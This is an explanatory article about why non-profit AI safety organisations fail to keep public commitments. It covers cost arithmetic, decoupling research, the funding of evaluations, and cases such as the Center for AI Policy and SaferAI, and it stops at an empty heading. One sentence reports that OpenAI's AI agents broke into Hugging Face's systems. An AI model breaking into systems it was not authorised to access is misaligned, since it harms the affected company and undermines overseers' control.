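# Implementation gaps at non-profit AI organisations: telling a lack of resources from a lack of commitment

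## What is an implementation gap at a non-profit AI organisation?

An implementation gap is the difference between what an organisation promised to do and what it has done by the promised date. Many non-profits that build, test, study or criticise artificial intelligence make public promises about safety, such as to test a model before releasing it, screen the data that goes into it, oversee a company, or publish their findings. Some gaps arise because the organisation had too little money or too few people, and others because its leaders preferred to spend on something else, but outsiders can't always tell which.

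Harbour Commons, an invented example, is a non-profit with eleven staff that trains language models and gives them away. In January it announces that, before its next release, an outside team will test whether the new model helps people break into computer systems. In October it releases the model without that test, and the January announcement is still on its website.

Several explanations fit these facts. A donor may have withdrawn in June and left no money for the testers. The only engineer who knew how to prepare the model for them may have quit. The director may have had the money and spent it on a longer training run, because a better model attracts more attention than a test report. Or perhaps a funder wanted a safety plan in January, the director wrote one in an afternoon, and nobody asked what the test would cost.

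### Terms and arithmetic

The January announcement is a commitment, meaning a public statement in which an organisation tells the public, donors, a regulator or other organisations that it will do a specific thing. "We take safety seriously" is not a commitment, because there is no point at which anyone could show that the organisation had failed to keep it. Capacity means the money, staff, skills, computing power, access and legal authority that an organisation can use to carry out a commitment.

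A capacity shortfall is a gap that arises because the commitment requires more resources than the organisation could have devoted to it. A value failure is a gap that arises because the organisation could have carried out the commitment but gave priority to something else. A value failure need not involve bad faith, since the definition also covers a director who cancels a promised test to pay for an urgent security repair. An overpromise is a commitment that the organisation could have foreseen it would be unable to carry out. Because this term describes the commitment rather than the gap, a case can be both an overpromise and a capacity shortfall. Calling a commitment an overpromise does not settle how much blame it deserves.

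Simple arithmetic gives a first sorting. Let *k* be the cost of carrying out the commitment. Let *U* be the organisation's unrestricted funds, meaning money it may spend as it chooses, unlike a grant tied to one project. Let *a* be the amount it allocates to the commitment. Then:

- if *k* > *U*, the gap points to capacity;
- if *a* < *k* ≤ *U*, the gap points to priorities;
- if anyone could have foreseen *k* > *U* when the organisation made the promise, the commitment was an overpromise.

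Suppose preparing the Harbour Commons model for testing costs $40,000 and the outside team charges $140,000, so *k* is $180,000. Staff prepare the model and the work stops there, so *a* is $40,000. The annual budget is $2.4 million, but nearly all of it is reserved for named projects. Whether the gap suggests a lack of resources or a lack of commitment depends on two figures that the public has not seen.

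| *U* as forecast in January | *U* in October | *k* | *a* | Points to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 | $40,000 | Priorities |
| $300,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 | $40,000 | Capacity |
| $90,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 | $40,000 | Capacity, after an overpromise |

The inequalities suggest a cause but don't prove it. The result depends heavily on how the analyst measures *U*. If $200,000 of the $300,000 in the top row already pays for rent and an accountant, only $100,000 is free, and the diagnosis changes to a lack of capacity. Money that a donor gave for the test should count as available even though it is restricted. Promises also compete for the same money. If Harbour Commons had made three, costing $180,000, $100,000 and $90,000, it could have afforded any one of them from $300,000 but not all three, which total $370,000. At least one would have gone unmet,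 though the director would still have chosen which. If *a* is at least *k* and the test still hasn't happened, the problem is staff, skills or access, or a bad estimate of the cost.

### Decoupling

Sociologists have studied unkept policies for about half a century under the name of decoupling, a lasting separation between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic account. Laws, professions and public opinion shape what a proper organisation is expected to have: a personnel department, a research unit, a safety programme. An organisation that adopts these gains legitimacy, and with it resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the programme does any good. But the programme interferes with the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly, different outsiders want incompatible things,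 and ceremonial activity uses resources without adding to output. Dropping the programme would forfeit the legitimacy, and enforcing it strictly would create a record of the inconsistency. So managers keep the programme on paper, let daily work depart from it and avoid inspecting the gap closely, and trustees and accrediting agencies often avoid inspecting it too. Managers also keep goals vague. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals undertake to treat patients, not to cure them.

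Meyer and Rowan wrote that this behaviour occurs mainly where outsiders find the output hard to appraise, and their examples included research and development units. A safety test whose quality few people can judge fits that description. Meyer and Rowan called the good faith that people display "in no way fraudulent", and noted that committed staff often work informally to make things come out right.

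A lack of money plays little part in this explanation, since rich and poor organisations face the same conflicting demands. *Explaining institutional decoupling* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examined large US corporations that adopted share buyback programmes, and found that some of the programmes remained largely symbolic. The gap was more likely where top executives had power over the board, according to the summary in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022).

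*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not put it into practice, which can happen "due to the lack of will or capacity" (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012, *Decoupling revisited*). In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the practice has no clear connection with the goal. If Harbour Commons had paid for its test, but the test had been too crude to detect any skill at hacking, there would have been no implementation gap and the public would have been no safer. Bromley and Powell considered means–ends decoupling the more common and consequential form, partly because it often diverts resources from an organisation's core goals. This can be especially hard on a small non-profit, which has to spend as much on keeping a useless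 promise as on keeping a useful one.

Bromley, Hwang and Powell also provide the best evidence here on ordinary non-profits. They interviewed the leaders of 200 charities, randomly sampled from the San Francisco Bay Area, about half of which had annual budgets below $200,000. Ninety-three of the charities had a strategic plan or were writing their first, and 80 leaders discussed theirs in enough detail for the researchers to code their answers. The plan went unimplemented at 24 organisations and became routine at 49. The director of a youth centre found planning helpful only "because it's what other people want". The leader of an infertility support group had planned in earnest, then realised that the group could not afford to hire anyone. Bromley and colleagues discuss both cases under the same heading, symbolic adoption.

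Financial hardship was only slightly more common among organisations that had not implemented their plans. Of these, 19 of 24 (79%) felt the economic downturn of 2002–04, compared with 34 of the 49 (69%) that had used their plans. The difference in broad participation in planning was larger, at 67% against 90%. The samples are small, and the coders agreed on whether an organisation was using its plan only 74% of the time, but the results suggest that a shortage of money is weak evidence that the shortage caused a particular implementation gap. Smaller organisations were also less likely to have a plan at all, so a count of unimplemented plans leaves out many of the groups with the least capacity.

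Strategic plans differ from public safety promises, and no comparable survey of AI non-profits exists, but the difficulty of reading motives probably carries over. Even after interviews of 90 to 150 minutes, Bromley and colleagues could not say whether one frustrated director's plan had lapsed on purpose or by accident. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled for different reasons. Where the response arose locally, without coordination across the firm, it could be intentional or emerge without anyone deciding on it. The arithmetic above would classify an affordable promise that everyone forgot as a matter of priorities, which is defensible but obscures the fact that nobody chose to drop it.

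### Four kinds of AI non-profit

What an AI non-profit promises depends on what it does, and so does the resource most likely to run out.

Publishers of models and data, such as EleutherAI, LAION and the Allen Institute for AI, release their work for others to build on. They typically promise to document what went into a dataset, filter out illegal or private material, and test a model before release. Keeping these promises takes computing power and skilled labour. Both cost money, so *k*, *U* and *a* describe such promises fairly well.

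Research and evaluation groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, study the risks of AI or measure what models can do. They promise to carry out evaluations, publish the results and disclose who pays them. Often they lack the access they need to keep these promises. A company decides whether an outside evaluator may examine its unreleased model, and giving the evaluator more unrestricted funds may not change that decision.

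Watchdogs and advocates, such as the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, commit to monitoring companies, keeping their trackers and scorecards current, and holding everyone to the same standard. This work mainly requires ongoing staff time. A small team can launch a tracker in a few weeks and then struggle for years to keep it up to date.

Other non-profits are foundations that control a company. The prominent example is the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Such a foundation promises to oversee safety decisions, hold the company to its mission and spend money on charitable work. It may be very rich but lack independent staff, inside information or the legal authority to overrule anyone, and *U* measures none of these.

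### Funding and public accounts

Most AI non-profits get their money from foundation grants, individual gifts, government contracts and fees, and some rely on donated computing time. Grants are often tied to a project, so an organisation with a budget in the millions can still have a small *U*. For US organisations, the main public record is Form 990, the annual return that most larger tax-exempt organisations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The full form is compulsory for those with at least $200,000 in gross receipts or $500,000 in total assets. Smaller organisations can file a shorter version, and those with receipts normally of $50,000 or less need only send an electronic postcard, so the poorest groups disclose the least.

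The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) requires a charity to describe what its three largest programmes accomplished and what each cost. The charity must also report whether it stopped or significantly changed any significant programme, and break down its spending by type, such as salaries, legal fees and information technology. An analyst can therefore see when a large safety programme disappears from one year to the next. The balance sheets in this form and in the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF*, the return for private foundations, separate net assets with donor restrictions from those without. The unrestricted figure is the nearest public approximation to *U*, though it can include assets such as computers and furniture, which the organisation cannot spend on a test.

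Form 990 leaves out information that matters for AI. Filers exclude donated services and donated use of equipment from their revenue and expenses, so a group that trains models on free computing time can look much poorer than it is. The return also arrives late. For a calendar year, it is due on 15 May of the following year, and filers can get an automatic extension on request. An organisation must keep each return open to inspection for three years, but according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*, only private foundations have to name their contributors. Someone checking Harbour Commons's story about a donor who withdrew might not be able to find out who the donor was. The form gives a rough idea of *U*, but it seldom shows *a* for a single promise and has no line for *k*.

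### What a wrong judgement costs

An analyst who mistakes a shortage for indifference punishes people who meant what they said. Donors may leave, *U* falls further, and the next promise becomes harder to keep. Other small organisations may decide it is safer to promise nothing, or to promise so vaguely that no one can tell whether they kept their word. The opposite mistake lets an organisation collect the trust and grants that a promise attracts without spending the money needed to keep it. If analysts always accept "we ran out of funds" as an excuse, a director who spent the money on a longer training run can use it too.

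The model goes untested in both cases, but the remedy differs. If Harbour Commons lost its donor, a new unrestricted grant of $90,000 would raise *U* to $180,000, just enough to pay for the test. If it had $300,000 all along, the same grant would raise *U* to $390,000 without changing the director's priorities. A donor who wanted the test in that case would do better to restrict the grant to paying for it.

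## How does a shortage of money or staff stop a commitment from being carried out?

### Fixed costs

A safety test costs much the same for an organisation with ten employees as for one with a thousand, because the price depends on the model, the tasks and the number of repetitions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists recent prices for testing AI agents, models that work through long tasks using software tools. One run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 including grading. Running nine models through nine benchmarks once each for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking, cost about $40,000.

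Running a test once isn't really enough to show how reliable an agent is. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight attempts. Repeating every test eight times would raise the cost of the leaderboard to about $320,000 and of a PaperBench result to $76,000. The PaperBench figure is about 3% of a year's spending for a non-profit with a budget of $2.4 million, and 0.03% for a company with a budget a hundred times as large.

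The cost of carrying out a commitment can also rise before it is due. Models now score so highly on older hacking tests that evaluators need harder ones. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a test in which models must find serious, unpublished flaws in software. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

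An organisation that can't afford the full test may run a cheaper one. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that agents could use on each task. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks in the hacking suite only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million. So an organisation short of money can keep its promise to test but stop each attempt early, and publish a low score that reflects its budget more than the model's abilities.

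Security has a similar minimum cost. Even a very small organisation needs someone to control access to unreleased models and fix the flaws that outsiders report. The evaluation group METR offers $328,000 to $579,000 a year for such a person in its job listing, *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. The bottom of that range is about 14% of a $2.4 million budget. A company with a thousand employees needs a larger security team than a group of ten does, but not one a hundred times larger. A small group can hire a part-time consultant instead, but the consultant will not notice a break-in on a day off.

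### Grants that pay for projects

A funder who pays for a dataset usually pays for little else. Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard of the Bridgespan Group, a consulting firm, studied four US youth charities and interviewed leaders of others for *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2009). They reported that none of the four charities' government contracts allowed more than 15% for indirect costs such as finance, personnel and fundraising. Foundations typically allowed 10% to 15%. In a survey they cite, 80% of foundations made some grants for general operating costs, but the median foundation put only 20% of its grant money into such grants.

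One charity advised by Bridgespan calculated that administering a government grant cost about 31% of the grant's value, but the funder allowed only 13%. On a $500,000 grant, the charity would have to pay the $90,000 difference from its unrestricted funds, leaving less money for commitments the grant didn't cover.

Safety promises often depend on staff who serve all of an organisation's projects, such as the engineer who answers security reports and the manager who books outside testers, so no single funder has a reason to pay for them. Even a director can lack a salary. One small AI non-profit said in its funding appeal on the grant-making platform Manifund that its director had been living on other grants.

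### The starvation cycle

"The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle", by Gregory and Howard, describes a loop that begins when funders underestimate what it costs to run a non-profit. Non-profits feel pressure to match the estimate, because a charity that alone reported its true costs would look wasteful beside its rivals. So they spend too little on overhead and report less than they spend. The low reports then confirm the funders' estimate, and the next grants are just as tight.

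The four charities reported overhead of 13% to 22% of spending, but their actual overhead was 17% to 35%. The earlier Nonprofit Overhead Cost Study examined more than 220,000 tax returns and found that over a third of the organisations reported no fundraising costs. It described the resulting culture inside non-profits as "low pay, make do, and do without". In one network of youth programmes, staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand. In the study's survey, only 36% of organisations felt pressure over overhead from government agencies, 30% from donors and 24% from foundations.

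In *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, Lecy and Searing (2014) looked for a sector-wide trend in overhead in 288,160 US tax returns from 1985 to 2007. Average reported overhead fell from 20.9% of spending to 18.3%. Administrative costs fell further, from 19.1% to 15.3%, while fundraising rose from 1.8% to 3%. The decline held after the researchers adjusted for organisations' size and field. The share of spending that went to ordinary staff wages fell, as did the share that went to professional fees, such as those of accountants and lawyers, while executives' share rose.

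The theory predicts this trend, but the trend doesn't confirm the loop. Lecy and Searing could not tell how much of the fall came from real cuts and how much from changes in reporting, and they had no measure of what funders expected. Cheaper office software might also have lowered administrative costs without harming anyone. Their yearly estimates reach their lowest point in 2003, about 3 percentage points below 1985, then recover slightly to 2.5 points below by 2007, which is odd for a self-reinforcing cycle.

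The fall is also modest, amounting to $26,000 a year for a non-profit with $1 million in revenue, less than the price of three PaperBench runs. Reported overhead varied more with an organisation's size than it fell over two decades. The median was about 8% at revenues near $100,000, where volunteers do much of the work. It rose to 12.6% at around $550,000, then declined slowly as organisations spread their fixed costs over more activity.

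Lecy and Searing found no solid research linking low overhead to worse performance at non-profits. Well-run organisations tend to adopt many good practices at once, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate, and the damage from spending too little on administration may take years to appear. The nearest evidence they cite is about survival. Tuckman and Chang (1991) found that organisations in the lowest fifth for administrative spending were vulnerable to financial shocks, and later work supported this finding. An organisation that cannot absorb such a shock may be unable to keep a commitment that falls due months later.

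### An experiment with capacity grants

If having too little money for overhead keeps non-profits from doing what they intend, paying for overhead should help. The US government tried this through the Compassion Capital Fund, a programme for community groups whose other funders often paid only for direct services. In *The impact of capacity-building programs on nonprofits*, Minzner, Klerman and colleagues (2014) presented their evaluation of the programme as the first in the field to use random assignment. The official report, *Improving Capacity among Nonprofits* (Minzner, Jastrzab and colleagues, 2010), gives a fuller account.

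Ten regional organisations took applications from local non-profits, which mostly ran services such as youth programmes, education and housing. The researchers randomly assigned 237 eligible applicants to receive help and 217 to a control group, which would get no individual advice or grant from the programme for 15 months but could look for help elsewhere. The first group averaged 43 hours of individual advice, and the control group averaged 15. About 78% of the first group also received a grant, averaging $10,712, or roughly a tenth of a typical participant's budget. They could spend it on computers, software or consultants, but not on direct services.

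| Outcome | Helped group, before and after | Control group, before and after | Adjusted effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has a written strategic plan | 43% → 64% | 45% → 53% | +11 points |
| Assessed its own strengths and needs in the past year | 44% → 86% | 41% → 59% | +27 points |
| Has written job descriptions for paid staff | 80% → 93% | 79% → 83% | +9 points |
| Has enough working computers | 28% → 63% | 22% → 41% | +21 points |
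| Number of funding sources | 2.6 → 2.5 | 2.8 → 1.8 | +0.8 |

The group that received help gained more than the control group in all five areas studied: organisation, programmes, revenue, leadership and community ties. The groups differed significantly on 30 of 120 individual outcomes, compared with about six expected by chance alone. One of the 30, money received from state and local government, favoured the control group. The largest gain in the table is partly circular, because the programme began by assessing each organisation's needs.

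Organisations rated their own progress on various tasks using a scale. Those that chose the step "Know we should work on this, but we lack the time or resources" were reporting a capacity shortfall. Later steps were having a plan and having begun to carry it out. Help moved more organisations to the stage of action on several tasks, including evaluating their own effectiveness and managing their finances.

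But the experiment measured only capacity, using the organisations' own answers. The researchers did not study whether services improved or clients were better off. They found no significant effect on the number of staff, the number of clients served, or the use of regular budgets and audits. The average grant would pay for just one PaperBench run. No comparable experiment on AI non-profits exists, and this one mostly shows that small amounts of money and advice help organisations complete small management tasks.

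A later study followed the finances of more than 400 non-profits that had applied to one large foundation, according to NC State University. Capacity grants seemed to improve finances whatever their stated purpose, and the researchers, quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly (2016), suggested that the money itself might matter more than the training. But the foundation chose who received the grants, so the recipients may have been stronger applicants to begin with. The Stanford Social Innovation Review points out that help also takes up staff time, even when a funder pays for it. In the government experiment, 13% of the group assigned to receive help reported receiving none, and Minzner and colleagues thought that some had decided the grant wasn't worth the trouble.

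### Hiring, departures and pay

A one-year grant seldom funds a full year of work, because hiring takes months. Suppose the money arrives in January, the organisation interviews until April, and the new engineer starts in June. That leaves seven months, so if the promised work takes nine, the grant runs out two months before the engineer can finish. A cautious director may wait for the renewal before advertising the job, and then nobody starts. It is not known how often this happens at AI non-profits, but they do have reasons to hire slowly.

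MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior people to supervise others. Each can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so an organisation may have money for new staff but be unable to use it. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and many want to watch candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship before hiring them. These are impressions rather than counts, and the interviewees came from companies and government bodies as well as non-profits.

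When an organisation has few senior staff, a promise may depend on one person. If each employee has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 20% chance of losing the only employee who understands a task. If two employees understand it, the chance of losing both is 4%, as long as their decisions are independent. In a small group they may not be, because a funding scare can prompt everyone to look for work at once. In the government experiment, some non-profits returned their grants after the director who had applied for them left. A promise can also be forgotten if the only person who remembers it leaves.

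Many of those who leave can earn far more at an AI company. Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in one quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per worker each month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). About $1.1 billion of this was stock, according to Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* ("Anthropic's staff costs revealed"), who put the workforce at 5,300. The remaining $600 million covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. At that rate, a full year comes to about $830,000 per person in stock and roughly $450,000 in other costs. At OpenAI, stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). A few very large awards may pull these averages up.

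A rich non-profit can come close to matching the salaries at AI companies, but it has no shares to offer. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered base pay of $250,000 to $450,000, and its *Careers* page describes its salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". Matching salaries also makes each commitment more expensive to carry out. Twelve researchers at the bottom of METR's range would cost $3 million a year before benefits. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, argue that scientific institutions should build collaborative, mission-driven teams instead of competing for stars with enormous pay. That may attract people who care about the mission, but METR's advertised pay suggests that at least one leading non-profit doesn't expect the mission alone to be enough to recruit researchers.

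### Computing power and access to models

Access to computing power depends mostly on money. Hugging Face's article assumes that an H100, a chip widely used for AI, rents for $2.50 an hour, and an organisation can rent as many hours as it can pay for. But access to an unreleased model still depends on the company that built it.

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that companies sometimes gave them days to study a new model, when they used to have weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection that cut them off when they reached a usage limit. For example, a non-profit might promise to run 100 tasks at 20 million tokens each, or 2 billion tokens in all. If the company allows 200,000 tokens a minute, the tests would take about seven days running nonstop. If the company gives it three days, the non-profit can complete only 43 tasks, even if it receives another $1 million in donations.

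Companies grant this access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. This could make an evaluator slower to publish an unwelcome result, and an outsider would struggle to tell that delay from one caused by a lack of time.

Outside evaluators also carry out only a minority of evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. The companies did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and some outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

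### A budget for twelve people

Suppose that a year after its missed test, the invented non-profit Harbour Commons has twelve staff and an income of $3 million, made up of $2.5 million in project grants and $500,000 in unrestricted donations. Its funders let it use 10% of the grants, or $250,000, for shared costs, so it has $750,000 for everything outside the projects themselves.

The organisation has promised that this year it will remove personal information from its training data, fix any security flaw within 30 days of a report, and run PaperBench eight times on its new model before releasing it in October.

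| Item | Cost | Paid from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine project staff, who also clean the training data | $1,710,000 | Project grants |
| Computing for projects | $540,000 | Project grants |
| Director, operations manager and safety engineer | $520,000 | Shared-cost money |
| Rent, insurance, accounting, travel and laptops | $150,000 | Shared-cost money |
| Eight PaperBench runs | $76,000 | Shared-cost money |
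| Left over | $4,000 | |

In January the plan is affordable, so Harbour Commons has not overpromised. In June a donor fails to send an expected $100,000, leaving the organisation $96,000 short. The operations manager costs $130,000 a year, so dismissing them from July would save $65,000, but then nobody would write the reports on which the project grants depend. Dismissing the safety engineer, who costs $190,000 a year, would save $95,000 but end the work on security flaws. Cancelling the PaperBench runs would save $76,000 without breaking a contract or cutting a job. The director cancels them and takes the remaining $20,000 from the travel and laptop budgets.

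Harbour Commons cuts the test first because it is a single large cost, due late in the year, that no funder has asked for. It keeps the data cleaning because a grant pays for it. Neither reason has much to do with which promise matters more for safety. The cut results from a capacity shortfall, since the three salaries and the shared costs already exceed the remaining money. The funders could have prevented it without giving more, by letting Harbour Commons use 14% of the same grants for shared costs. The extra $100,000 would have replaced the lost donation, and the projects would have had $100,000 less for computing.

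Now suppose the donor pays, but the safety engineer leaves for an AI company on 1 July. Nobody else can fix the security flaws or prepare the model for testing. A replacement at the bottom of METR's range would cost $164,000 for the rest of the year. Harbour Commons could just afford that with the unspent salary, the test money and its spare $4,000, but only $11,000 would be left for tests, enough for one of the eight runs. It would also owe the new engineer $328,000 the following year. The director looks for someone cheaper but has found nobody by December. Harbour Commons breaks two promises and ends the year with $175,000 unspent, so an outsider reading only its accounts could easily conclude that it had chosen not to keep them.

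## What has gone undone at small AI non-profits, and why?

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small group in Washington that tried to persuade the US Congress to pass binding AI safety laws. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal for donations, warning that CAIP would have to shut down unless it found more money within 30 days. CAIP closed because it didn't find enough.

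The appeal included one plan specific enough to check, which was to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington for a national day of action in the autumn of 2025. CAIP had built a network of volunteers at 25 colleges and was trying to recruit more through the national associations of teachers, social workers, psychologists and firefighters. The closure ended the plan, at least under CAIP's name.

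Whether this was a broken promise is debatable. Green-Lowe told donors about the day of action in the same document in which he warned that CAIP might be gone in a month, so they could reasonably assume the plan depended on their money. A student who had heard only that there would be a day of action had no such warning. Still, "overpromise" seems too harsh, because Green-Lowe disclosed the risk before anyone had to rely on the plan.

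CAIP's larger aim was for its proposals to be familiar and well understood when a disaster or public pressure finally made Congress act. Green-Lowe wrote that Congress might do nothing about a subject for years however well advocates argued, so CAIP did not set out to pass its model law in any particular year. This may be a sensible way to lobby, but it gave outsiders no date by which to judge whether CAIP had failed.

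CAIP was always small. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It hired its first professionals that winter, and much of the volunteer team left soon afterwards. CAIP had hired Green-Lowe to work on legislation, but he ended up also managing the staff and, until October 2024, writing every funding application. CAIP did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025. Green-Lowe estimated that it had averaged about six full-time positions.

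| Work | Position at the time of the appeal |
| --- | --- |
| Meetings with congressional offices | 406 |
| A model AI safety law | Published in April 2024, revised in April 2025 |
| Changes to other people's bills | Three offices accepted edits; none of the bills passed |
| Safety proposals for the 2026 defence and spending bills | 15 submitted, with CAIP still pressing for them |
| Demonstrations of AI risks on Capitol Hill | 14 university teams took part in February 2025 |
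| National day of action | Planned for autumn 2025 |

Six people held 406 meetings in under two years, or at least 17 a month, which is a lot for a team that size. But these are a fundraiser's own figures, and outsiders can't check the most impressive claim, that three offices accepted edits. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would have broken Washington's customs. He blamed the bills' failure on an unusually unproductive Congress.

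#### Why the money ran out

CAIP said it closed because it had no money, and the closure itself makes this credible. A group with hidden reserves would not normally close, even if its director had a reason to exaggerate the risk of closure when raising funds. Green-Lowe had also warned that closing would damage CAIP's relationships in Congress and make things harder for later advocates, so he had good reasons to avoid it.

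It is harder to explain why nobody would fund CAIP. Donors told Green-Lowe that other projects seemed more valuable, but he could not work out what criteria they were using. At least one donor tried to estimate how much good CAIP's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. A group that pursues ambitious laws with little chance of passing in a given year will do badly on closeness to passing, even if its laws would do a lot of good.

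Some of CAIP's problems were internal. It had hired quickly, and several employees did not suit their jobs. It lacked technical expertise and had to reorganise, its staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two of the founding team left early. People familiar with AI safety funding later said that such problems, more than any general dislike of advocacy, explained why CAIP struggled to raise money. Hiring also made its money run out sooner. For example, an organisation with enough cash to pay six people for ten months can last only six months if it employs ten.

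Funders also worried about advocacy in general, because a clumsy campaign can turn an issue into a partisan dispute or lock in a bad law, whereas a poor research paper usually just wastes the grant. CAIP had tried to reduce the first risk by working with both parties.

Its legal form made fundraising harder still. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a kind of US non-profit that may lobby and support candidates much more freely than an ordinary charity. Donors can't deduct gifts to such a group from their taxes, and many foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts holding money already set aside for charity) can't give to one, so CAIP was cut off from a large part of American giving. It chose the form because it wanted to tell Congress openly which laws to pass.

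The cost of the day of action, *k*, almost certainly exceeded CAIP's unrestricted funds, *U*, so the gap, if there was one, was a capacity shortfall. But *U* was low because several funders with money had considered CAIP and preferred other projects. The work therefore stopped because of the funders' priorities. CAIP had announced the day of action, but the funders had not promised it to anyone.

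If funders turned CAIP down because it was badly run, CAIP helped cause its own shortage of money, and an emergency grant might have paid for the day of action but left the group in the same position a year later. If they turned it down because they were too cautious about advocacy, the same grant might have rescued a sound organisation. Both explanations fit the closure, and the funders, who are best placed to know which is right, have not published their assessments.

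### A project that a funder wanted to support

An assessment of this kind does exist for SaferAI, the group whose director had been living on other grants. SaferAI rates how well AI developers manage risk and helps write standards in Europe and elsewhere. Its Manifund page is useful evidence of scarcity, but it does not describe a broken promise. SaferAI's leaders expected to spend their next $300,000 on hiring machine-learning researchers and research assistants, getting more time from part-time senior staff, and paying the director. They thought they could use more than €2 million in all.

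After examining the project, Adam Gleave, who was distributing a budget through the site, wrote that in principle he would be excited to fund at least the $300,000, the first part of what SaferAI needed. He had about $125,000 left, and gave SaferAI most of it. If SaferAI had publicly promised the work that the $300,000 was meant to pay for, Gleave's comment would be good evidence that a later gap came from a lack of money.

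Gleave also expected SaferAI's management to come under strain, because the organisation had grown quickly under inexperienced leaders and was working on standards, ratings and direct policy advice at once. More money might not have solved this, since hiring researchers would have given the same few managers more people to supervise. SaferAI planned to narrow its focus over the following six months, which might help more than another grant.

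### Is money still scarce in late 2026?

Funding is not scarce for the largest groups. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is 120 times the sum SaferAI was seeking. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in the field. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

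Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from its main partner, the foundation Good Ventures, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It was also advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give.

Far more money may follow when AI companies sell shares to the public. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. As Stan pointed out, this was a modelled projection rather than a commitment, and it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) also expected the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

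Anthropic has since gone public. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Most of the $40 billion would probably go to other causes. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours global health as well as AI safety. Even 1% of Berger's figure would be $400 million a year, a large addition to a field in which a director's salary can depend on $300,000. But pledged shares cannot pay wages until the donor sells them and someone decides where the money should go. A small group that missed a deadline in October 2026 could not have met it with money that its founders' friends expected to give away in 2027.

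#### The risk of a crash

Money from AI shares could also disappear quickly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for a strategy meeting in October, Chen (2026) asked how likely it was that the value or revenue of the leading AI companies would fall drastically, say by 80%, within two years. One of about five people who commented reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, and said they would have guessed higher. The estimate is an informal guess, but a 10% chance of losing most of one's funding would matter to any director planning two years ahead.

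Chen thought the exposure went beyond employees of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation. He suspected that two established donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also had much of their wealth tied to AI. A donor who held $1 billion in AI shares and gave away 5% of their value each year would give $50 million. If the shares fell by 80%, that would drop to $10 million. If most donors hold similar shares, having several donors does little to protect a non-profit from such a fall.

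One commenter suggested that this might not matter much, because money for AI safety could be worth far less if AI crashed. That may be right for the field as a whole, but it would not help an organisation that had promised in 2026 to maintain a public database until 2029 and had budgeted on grants from people who owned AI shares. Directors can now foresee this risk, so a fall in a donor's shares would be a weaker excuse for breaking a promise made today than for breaking one made several years ago.

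Stan also said that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If their value fell, evaluators could have less money just when the companies were trying to cut costs.

### Disputed totals

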